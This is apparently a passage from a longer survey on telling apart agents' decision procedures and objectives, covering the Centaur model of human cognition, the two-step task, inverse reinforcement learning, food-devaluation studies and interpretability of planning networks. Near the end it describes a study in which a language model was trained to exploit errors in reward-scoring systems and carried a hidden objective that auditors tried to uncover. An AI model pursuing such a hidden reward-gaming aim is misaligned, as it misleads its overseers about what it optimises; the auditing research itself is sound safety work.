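Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur further from its training in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*. They used it to predict how people in nine earlier studies answered questions about computer code, such as what a short program would print. Centaur's average score was 1.63 and Llama's was 1.85, a small difference of 0.17 standard deviations.

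Centaur did significantly better in seven of the nine studies. There was no clear difference in one study, and Centaur did slightly worse in another, which was about "atoms of confusion", small patterns of code that people tend to misread. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that Centaur's training may not cover the thinking involved in reading them. Both models did badly in the three studies that asked for longer written answers.

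These results support using Centaur instead of Llama for similar studies of programmers. Centaur was better on average, but Llama was better in one study, and nobody could have identified that study from Centaur's score on psychological experiments.

### Predicting a person and standing in for one

When Centaur predicts a choice, it has the person's real choices up to that point. A much simpler model can do well under these conditions. Suppose someone plays two slot machines for 100 turns, and the better machine becomes the worse one after turn 50. She plays the first machine for 55 turns, notices the change, and plays the second for the other 45. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule plays by itself, it never switches machines.

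Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a similar rule to explain why they tested Centaur on making its own choices as well as predicting people's. In a task like the slot-machine one, Centaur predicted the choices of a standard learning model better than Llama did. But when it made its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. They also gave Centaur a card-sorting test from outside its training, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. It made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

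The findings of Namazova and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Binz and colleagues on the "horizon task", which gives people either one or six free choices between two options. People explore more when they have six. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play the task by itself and found that it explored about as much as people do and earned a similar average reward (54.1, compared with 52.8 for people). Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better option at each stage, and found neither the effect of having more choices nor the improvement over time that people show. Both could be right because they measured different things, and a player can earn a normal total reward without making its good and bad choices at the normal times.

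A model can predict people's choices well and still play poorly, because it faces different situations in the two tests. In a prediction test, every history consists of choices that a person made. When Centaur plays by itself, one odd choice can lead to a history that no person would have produced, and its prediction score doesn't measure what it will do from there.

#### Instructions that nobody disobeyed

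Almost everyone in a psychological experiment tries to follow the instructions, so a model that uses the instructions can make the same predictions as one that infers the task from the questions and earlier answers. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested which of these the AI model Centaur does by changing the instructions to "Please choose option A." According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct before the change. Centaur's creators had not replied to Live Science's questions about this finding when it published the article.

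Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, and their result doesn't mean that such models use only patterns in people's answers. Oh and Gobet removed different kinds of information from the transcripts of 27 experiments and measured how much of their models' advantage over guessing remained. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of that advantage. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing.

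These were smaller models related to Centaur, not Centaur itself. But both findings would make sense if such models rely heavily on the material in each question and much less on the instructions. Their predictions would then stop being accurate if someone changed the instructions but kept the same questions.

### The two-step task

Psychologists use the experiment with spaceships and magic carpets, called the two-step task, to find out whether people plan ahead. It might therefore seem to reveal how an agent chooses as well as what it chooses.

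In the spaceship version, a player picks one of two rockets. Rocket A goes to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and the blue planet 30 per cent, while rocket B does the reverse. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may have treasure. The chance of finding treasure with each alien drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose a player takes rocket A, lands on the blue planet by an unlikely chance, and finds treasure. A *model-free* learner simply becomes more inclined to repeat what was rewarded, so it takes A again. A *model-based* learner uses its knowledge of where the rockets go. To simplify, let each planet have a single value, which starts at 0.5, and let the treasure raise the blue planet's value to 0.6. The rockets are then worth

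A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The model-based learner switches to B, which is more likely to take it back to the blue planet. If it had found nothing there, the blue planet's value would have fallen to 0.4, and A would have been better by 0.47 to 0.43. After an unlikely landing, the two learners therefore do opposite things:

| Previous turn | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
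|---|---|---|
| Likely planet, treasure | Same rocket | Same rocket |
| Likely planet, nothing | Other rocket | Other rocket |
| Unlikely planet, treasure | Same rocket | Other rocket |
| Unlikely planet, nothing | Other rocket | Same rocket |

Researchers have taken the pattern in the last column as a sign of planning. People usually show a mixture of the two patterns.

#### Planning without a plan

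Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that model-free agents can also produce the sign of planning under some conditions. One such agent treats the result of the previous turn as a cue, and learns by trial and error which rocket to take after each cue. In the spaceship story, it would learn four rules:

- After treasure on the red planet, take A.
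- After nothing on the red planet, take B.
- After treasure on the blue planet, take B.
- After nothing on the blue planet, take A.

These rules give the same choice of rocket as the model-based learner in every row of the table. For example, a player who took A, landed on the blue planet and found treasure will now take B. But the agent following the rules doesn't know where the rockets go and never looks ahead. It has four habits, which it would keep for a while if the rockets swapped destinations.

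Akam and colleagues also found that in some versions of the task, an even simpler model-free learner can appear to plan if researchers compare only one turn with the next. Better statistics can correct that error, but they can't correct the confusion between planning and habits based on cues. The seriousness of that confusion depends on the experiment, because an animal that practises for thousands of turns has plenty of time to learn the four rules, while a person who is told where the rockets usually go and then plays a few hundred turns has less need of them.

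The same problem affects one of the results for Centaur. Binz and colleagues let it play the two-step task by itself and estimated how model-based each run was. Some runs looked entirely model-based, some entirely model-free and some mixed, in proportions resembling those among people. This is evidence that Centaur can reproduce the variety in people's choices. But the estimate comes from the choices, so it can't show whether Centaur looks ahead or has learned something like the four rules.

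#### Other models with similar scores

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a fallacy to conclude from similar behaviour that a machine chooses the way people do. To support this, they tried to match Centaur's score on the two-step task without training a model on people's choices. They let five ordinary language models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, look up a file with an example of the task's reward scheme. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, where lower is better. The specialised psychological model scored 0.61 and Centaur scored 0.51, so the ordinary models beat the first and came close to the second.

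However, they did not match Centaur, and four of the five did significantly worse in an approximate statistical test. Da Pelo and colleagues also had to estimate the models' probabilities by asking for each decision 150 times, whereas Centaur's probabilities come directly from its network. The scores depended heavily on what was in the file. Without the current turn's reward information, two of the models scored 0.669 and 0.688, hardly better than guessing.

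The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary language models predict people as well as Centaur does, but better evidence that models prepared in quite different ways can get similar scores. The argument against inferring a mechanism from accurate predictions depends only on the second claim.

### Prediction without a mechanism

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that it leads away from one because it proposes no mechanism. Existing theories of cognition rule out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues think one could train Centaur to reproduce even that pattern, so its success with human data doesn't show which mechanisms people have.

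This objection applies more to the method than to the finished model. Once Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur, its predictions for the magic-carpet experiment could have been wrong, so the experiment was a fair test of Centaur as a predictor. The predictions were fairly good, but if they had been wrong, it is hard to say which idea about the mind would have been refuted.

*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how it continues, without taking part in the experiment itself. Predicting what a person will remember is a different task from remembering it, even when the answers match. The evaluation simulator similarly predicted an engineer's verdict on the code instead of giving its own.

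Bowers and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks even basic human limitations and behaves implausibly when an experimenter makes simple changes to a task. They add that psychologists, whose main aim is to explain behaviour, might learn little from Centaur even if it behaved like a person under such changes.

#### Orbits without gravity

Nobody knows the true mechanism of human behaviour well enough to check whether a model has learned it. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, avoided this problem by using simulated planetary orbits that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. They trained a neural network on these orbits until it predicted very accurately where each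 planet would go next.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had been using Newton's law to predict the orbits, but its force predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that described these predictions, they found one that looked nothing like Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

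The network seems to have learned ways of continuing an orbit that don't depend on a general law. Astronomers were in a similar position before Newton. Kepler's laws described the paths of the planets well, but they didn't cover falling objects or the tides, as Newton's theory later did.

The test shows that the network did not use knowledge of gravity when it learned a new task from a few examples, though it doesn't rule out that the network contains such knowledge. For anyone who hoped to apply the network to new problems in mechanics, the failure to use the knowledge matters more than whether it is present, and the accuracy of the predicted orbits did not reveal that failure.

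### When prediction is enough

*Instrumentalism* is the view that a scientific theory is a tool for prediction and doesn't have to be true in any further sense. On this view, if a model predicts correctly wherever we use it, asking whether it is really right adds nothing.

Even some of Centaur's critics accept part of this. Namazova and colleagues say that a simulated participant could be useful without explaining anything, just as AlphaFold usefully predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they physically fold. They object that Centaur doesn't yet behave enough like a participant.

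The instrumentalist is right about uses that stay within the tested situations and don't depend on what the agent wants. Helping the agent, for example, does depend on what it wants. A company that collects tolls on the bridge can forecast its income on ordinary days equally well with either model of the commuter. An engineer who plans to close the bridge can't treat the models as interchangeable, because they disagree about how many drivers will reach the barrier. The phrase "wherever we use it" covers both uses and so obscures this difference. To know that a model will predict correctly during the closure, the engineer needs either data from similar closures or a reason to believe that drivers compare routes, which is a belief about how they choose.

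Oh and Gobet propose a use for Centaur-like models that respects this limit. Such a model estimates how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. If a psychologist's theory predicts much less, it is missing something, and the choices the theory gets wrong may suggest what. This use doesn't require the network to work like a mind. Oh and Gobet trust the estimate only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

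#### A simulator with errors

A model can be useful even when its predictions are somewhat wrong. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used Centaur in place of people to search for theories of how shoppers choose between two products with several ratings. The team included creators of Centaur and Strittmatter, who had worked on Namazova and colleagues' critique.

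An automated system started with two well-known theories. In each of 25 rounds, it designed experiments on which its two current theories disagreed, got choices from Centaur, kept the theory that fitted those choices better, and rewrote the other. Jagadish and colleagues tested the final two theories on ten experiments with real people. The final theories had errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the original two. Two theories that the same system had found using people's choices each had an error of 0.018, but those choices came from the ten experiments used for the test.

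Jagadish and colleagues explain that the choices simulated by Centaur only had to be closer to the better theory's predictions, which is easier than matching people exactly. Suppose 75 per cent of people would choose product B, but Centaur chooses it only 65 per cent of the time. If one theory predicts 80 per cent and the other predicts 40, Centaur's figure is closer to 80, so the system keeps the right theory. If the theories predict 80 and 60 per cent, Centaur's figure is closer to 60, so the system keeps the wrong one. They therefore recommend switching to human participants when the theories' predictions become too similar or the experiments move too far from Centaur's training. In their own study, they needed the test on people to show that the theories applied to people and not just to Centaur.

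## How can equivalent procedures be told apart?

An observer can tell two equivalent procedures apart by putting the agent in a situation where they would act differently, or by examining what happens inside the agent as it chooses. New situations can reveal a great deal about an agent's rewards if we already know how it plans. Internal evidence can help us work out how it plans. Neither method can distinguish a description of the agent from its negated pair, in which the agent has the opposite objective and pursues it in exactly the wrong way, because both descriptions fit the same behaviour and machinery.

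### Choosing a situation

The basic method is to list the candidate procedures, work out what each would do in various situations, find a situation where the predictions differ, and observe what happens. The corridor tests, levels in training that distinguish the candidates, and the experiment that gave models opposite beliefs about their grader all use this method.

The obvious test for the commuter is to close the bridge. Suppose we think she is three times as likely to compare routes as to drive from habit. On the morning of the closure, she will turn right with probability 0.95 if she compares routes and 0.1 if she drives from habit. If she turns right, the odds that she compares routes rise from 3 to 1 to 28.5 to 1. If she turns left, they fall to 1 to 6.

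With many candidate procedures, it helps to choose tests that divide them evenly. If there are eight candidates and a test has two possible results, an even split always leaves four, while a test that separates one candidate from the rest may leave seven.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to rewards. They let an experimenter choose the environments in which an agent acts, and assumed that the agent plans perfectly and is rewarded only for the states it reaches. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on one of the shortest paths. The experimenter can tell these explanations apart by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, y must be rewarding.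 With a discount factor of 0.9, its reward must be at least 0.9⁷ = 0.48 of the reward at x. If the agent still chooses x when x is 10 steps away and y is 4, the reward at y can be at most 0.9⁶ = 0.53 of the reward at x.

An experimenter who can arrange any dynamics needs few environments to estimate an agent's rewards. Suppose there are 16 states. The experimenter pairs them and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair, which shows which of the two it prefers. Four rounds of this find the best state, and four more find the worst. The experimenter sets their rewards to 1 and 0. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If a state's reward is 0.3, the agent will leave it for a 50 per cent chance of the best state but not for a 25 per cent chance, so the reward must lie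 between 0.25 and 0.5. Each gamble halves the range for all the states at once, and seven narrow it to less than 0.01. The whole procedure takes 15 environments.

We can set the highest reward to 1 and the lowest to 0 without changing behaviour, because a perfect planner acts the same if we multiply all its rewards by a positive number or add a constant to them. Experiments also can't rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, because it fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh exclude this case because a method that always recognised an agent with such a reward would misjudge other agents that behave the same way.

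Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also considered one who can only build walls and always picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They proved that this rule needs more experiments than the best possible plan by only a logarithmic factor. They tried it on a simulated grid of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With only one maze, even the best of the many estimates they tried was off by an average of more than 5 on the square it misjudged most.

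### Agents with different horizons

An agent may favour an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that this is the only ambiguity in inferring rewards from the policy of a certain kind of slightly random agent. The agent maximises its rewards plus a bonus for varying its choices, so it takes better actions more often but never rules out the others. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one free number per state, the state's long-run value. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward function produces both them and the observed policy.

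Watching a second agent with the same rewards and a different discount factor can settle the matter. Suppose that, compared with action B, action A changes the reward by x now and by y one step later, and that the two actions lead to the same place after that. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 takes A 7.4 times as often as B. If the bonus for variety has a weight of 1, A must be worth ln 7.4 = 2 more than B, so

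x + 0.9y = 2.

A could give a reward of 2 now and 0 later, or −2.5 now and 5 later. A second agent, with a discount factor of 0.5, chooses A and B equally often, so x + 0.5y = 0, where x is A's reward now and y is its reward later. Only the second pair of rewards fits both agents.

Cao and colleagues proved that two such agents are enough in general, provided their discount factors or environments differ sufficiently. An observer who knows the discount factors, the dynamics and the weight of the bonus can then work out every reward up to a constant added to all of them. If the two agents are nearly alike, small errors in measuring their behaviour cause large errors in the rewards. An error of 0.01 in the difference between the two equations shifts y by 0.025 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

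Observing an agent with a deadline can replace observing a second agent. On the last step of a run, the agent considers only the immediate reward of each action and the worth of the state it ends in. If the observer knows that worth, they can use the agent's final choices to compare the immediate rewards of the actions in each state, and its earlier choices to compare the states with one another. Cao and colleagues proved that one environment can then be enough, as long as the rewards don't change with time, the agent can reach every state by the same late step, and its actions vary enough in where they lead.

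#### When nobody knows the horizons

Observers rarely know how heavily people discount future rewards. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, considered experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. In their example, some intensive care doctors take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others because they give more weight to immediate changes in a patient's condition.

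The two equations above don't determine the rewards if the discount factors are unknown. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, the same choices imply that A loses 16 now and gains 20 later. A third expert adds an equation but also another unknown discount factor, so extra experts help only if we see them make enough different choices.

Yao and colleagues tested this in three small artificial problems with three experts each. They tried all combinations of discount factors at intervals of 0.01 and found a reward function that explained all three experts only when the discount factors were correct. With two experts in the simplest problem, they found a fitting reward function for each combination they tried. About 40 per cent of those reward functions did badly on new tasks.

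*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites this work as showing that experts with different horizons identify both the rewards and the discount factors. This overstates the result, because Yao and colleagues leave the question of when the rewards are identifiable to future work. When the experts planned perfectly, the method ranked their discount factors correctly but did not recover the exact values. The method also depends on the experts having the same aims. If two doctors want different outcomes from a treatment, the method may treat the difference in their aims as a difference in patience.

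### Inferring preferences and beliefs

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* surveys and connects the work of economists and computer scientists on such problems. By its count, the policy of an agent in a corridor with five cells and two actions depends on 56 unknown numbers (one discount factor, 5 for its rewards and 50 for its beliefs about where actions lead), but the policy provides only 5 numbers from which to infer them.

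Economists usually assume that beliefs are correct and the discount factor is known, so only the rewards remain to be estimated. They then often fix the reward of one action in each state, called an *anchor*. The survey describes a study of people reading serial fiction, in which the anchor is to stop reading, with a reward of zero from then on. Suppose a reader goes on to the next chapter three times out of four. Since stopping is worth zero, going on is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, on the usual scale. The researcher can then subtract the value the reader expects from later chapters to find the value of the next one.

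If stopping actually brings relief, the model will still fit every observed choice, but its rewards will be wrong, and its predictions about a new pricing scheme may be too.

Economists and computer scientists explain the randomness in people's choices differently. Economists assume that a person always takes the option she likes best, but has passing preferences that the researcher can't see. Computer scientists often assume that she values variety for its own sake. Under standard assumptions, both explanations give the same choice probabilities. But someone who could observe all her preferences, including passing ones, could predict each choice only under the first explanation.

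| Work | Assumption about the planner | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Plans perfectly in every environment | The scale and zero point of the rewards, and whether all rewards are equal |
| Cao and colleagues | Random in a known way, with known discount factors | A constant added to every reward |
| Yao and colleagues | Random in a known way, with unknown discount factors | Possibly both rewards and discount factors, if there are too few experts |
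| *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with anchors | Random in a known way, with correct beliefs and a known discount factor | Whether the anchors are right |

An observer doesn't always need to remove every ambiguity. Under a general test from Skalse and colleagues, data are sufficient for a purpose if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result for that purpose. The survey mentions a proof by Rolland and colleagues (2022) that watching experts in environments with sufficiently different dynamics can guarantee correct behaviour in a new one, even without full knowledge of the rewards.

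### Spoiling the food

All these methods take the planner as given and infer the reward. Psychologists who spoil an animal's food instead assume they know what the animal values and test whether that value guides its actions.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food from the lever, and the control group an aversion to the other food. When both groups were later allowed to press the lever but received no food, the experimental group pressed less. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

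The control group had also learned to avoid a food, so a general effect of that experience can't explain why one group pressed less than the other. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Because the lever gave no food during the test, the rats must have learned during training which food it produced.

#### The effect of long training

Adams later found that rats pressed less for devalued food after moderate training but kept pressing after extended training. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that a long series of studies replicated this. The finding became the standard evidence that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits.

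The pattern is less regular than that summary suggests. A few years after Adams's finding, Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested separate groups of rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of training, and devaluation affected only the 8-day group. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after free access to alcohol, though some had become less sensitive to devaluation over time and others more sensitive.

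An animal may use different procedures for different actions. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports that after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for devalued food but still adjusted how often they licked and how often they checked for food. An observer who watched only the lever would have concluded that the mice were acting out of habit.

#### People who keep pressing

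The effect has been still harder to find in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009, in an experiment comparing 16 people trained for one day with 15 trained for three. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) described five failed attempts to produce it, two of which used Tricomi's task. In another of the five, people pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. People who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing needlessly than people who had practised twice.

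Two later replications of Tricomi's experiment also found no effect of training. In both, many participants kept pressing for a snack they had already eaten their fill of, even after a single day of training. The researchers suggested that the task forms habits so quickly that more practice makes little difference.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues proposed instead that these people still wanted the snack because they could save it for later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. One and three days of training again gave similar results, but now most students stopped pressing for the devalued outcome. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In a reanalysis of the two earlier replications, habit-like pressing was also related to how well the devaluation had worked. The reanalysis was not planned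 in advance, but together with the new experiment it makes rapid habits the weaker explanation.

Someone who keeps pressing may therefore have an inflexible planner, or the experimenter may have misjudged their objective. Even if the experimenter is right about the objective, de Wit and colleagues point out that people may fail the test because their habits are unusually strong or because their goal-directed control is unusually weak.

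### Candidates that nobody listed

Testing procedures in a new situation can separate only the candidates someone has thought of, which is the main limit of the method. In the snack experiments, "goal-directed" and "habitual" seemed to cover every possibility until someone added "saving the snack for later", which predicts the same pressing as a habit. Similarly, if the commuter turns right on the morning of the closure, we can reject habit in favour of comparing routes, but she may have just followed the car in front. We left that possibility out when we calculated the odds of 28.5 to 1.

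The theorems about rewards cover every possible reward function but only one kind of planner, so they don't avoid this problem. If the agent in the maze were a hyperbolic discounter, whose preferences change as a reward gets closer, Amin and Singh's method would still model its choices as those of a perfect exponential planner.

If no reward function fits both agents, a case Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for, at least one of the assumptions is false. A good fit is much weaker evidence that the assumptions are true. Yao and colleagues found reward functions that fitted two experts perfectly even with the wrong discount factors.

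An observer can also test the agent in situations chosen without aiming to separate particular candidates. If the agent does something that none of the candidate procedures would produce, her list is incomplete, but she still has to think of what is missing.

### Looking for plans inside a network

Researchers often can't tell from records of behaviour whether an agent looks ahead or relies on a large stock of habits. If the agent is an artificial neural network, they can also record the activity of every unit while it chooses, and change that activity to see whether the agent acts differently.

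Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did both in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent had learned by trial and error, and its designers had not given it a search procedure or a model of what its moves would do. Earlier work had shown that it solved more levels if it had extra time to compute before moving, which was indirect evidence of planning.

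Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, simple formulas for predicting a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the probes revealed whole routes that the agent had not yet taken. The network developed these routes over several rounds of computation, extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed them when they didn't work.

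A probe can find information that a network contains but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore intervened at the relevant squares by adding the activity pattern for a different route. This could make the agent form and carry out the new plan, even when it was worse than the original.

This is good evidence that the agent plans, because a table of fixed responses, like the one agent T used in the corridor, has no intermediate plan to edit. The agent's objective is less certain. An agent whose objective is to get boxes onto targets and one whose objective is something that always accompanied this in training could form the same plans in every familiar level.

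#### The maze network

In an earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the objective itself in one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, this agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, or groups of units, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. By changing that activity by hand, they could draw the agent towards parts of the maze without cheese. Their control was partial because the network stored the information in several places and the agent also tended to go to the corner.

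This rules out the simplest account of the agent, that it ignores cheese and heads for the corner. It also makes a single objective doubtful. Mini and colleagues describe several goals, each influencing the agent in some contexts.

### Auditing a language model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could discover a model's objective without being told what it was. The researchers trained a language model on documents that described errors in the automated systems that score models' answers. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which is evidence that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from these systems.

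Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three that could examine its internals and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

Some of the successful teams used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity into many features that are often easier to interpret. Searching these features can suggest a candidate nobody had listed, an advantage over tests designed around known candidates. But the teams also used prompts designed to draw out unusual behaviour and searched the training data, where documents about the errors gave strong clues. Their success therefore doesn't show how much the network's internals alone would have revealed. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

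### Blind spots in internal evidence

Internal evidence that researchers gather only on familiar inputs can miss the same things as a record of familiar behaviour. Take a tiny network that turns an input x into the output

max(0, x) + w × max(0, x − 100).

If every input so far has been 100 or less, the second term has always been zero, so a network with w = 0 and one with w = −2 will have had the same activity in every unit and the same outputs. But given an input of 150, the first returns 150 and the second returns 50.

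The two networks differ in the weight w, which a researcher could read, but in a network with billions of weights she would first have to know that w mattered. She could also switch on the silent unit artificially and watch the output change, but she would have to judge whether any real input would switch it on.

Probes have a related weakness. If the cheese is in the top right corner of every maze, a probe for the cheese and a probe for the corner have identical training data, and the pattern they find could represent either. A researcher has to move the cheese to find out which, so interpreting the internal evidence requires a new situation.

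Researchers can reduce the problem by examining the internals again when a new input arrives. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this approach to try to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. They first identified internal variables that the model used to solve a task. For example, a model that judges whether a price falls within a range might compute whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. For each new input, they either checked whether the model was still computing these variables properly or used their values to predict whether its answer would be right.

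These predictions were better on unfamiliar inputs than predictions based on internal features that Huang and colleagues chose without regard to their causal role. The method predicts whether an answer is correct, which is narrower than identifying the model's goal. It also requires researchers to know in advance which variables the model should be using. If an unfamiliar input activates a mechanism they have never seen, they may be able to tell that the usual one has stopped working but not what the model will do instead.
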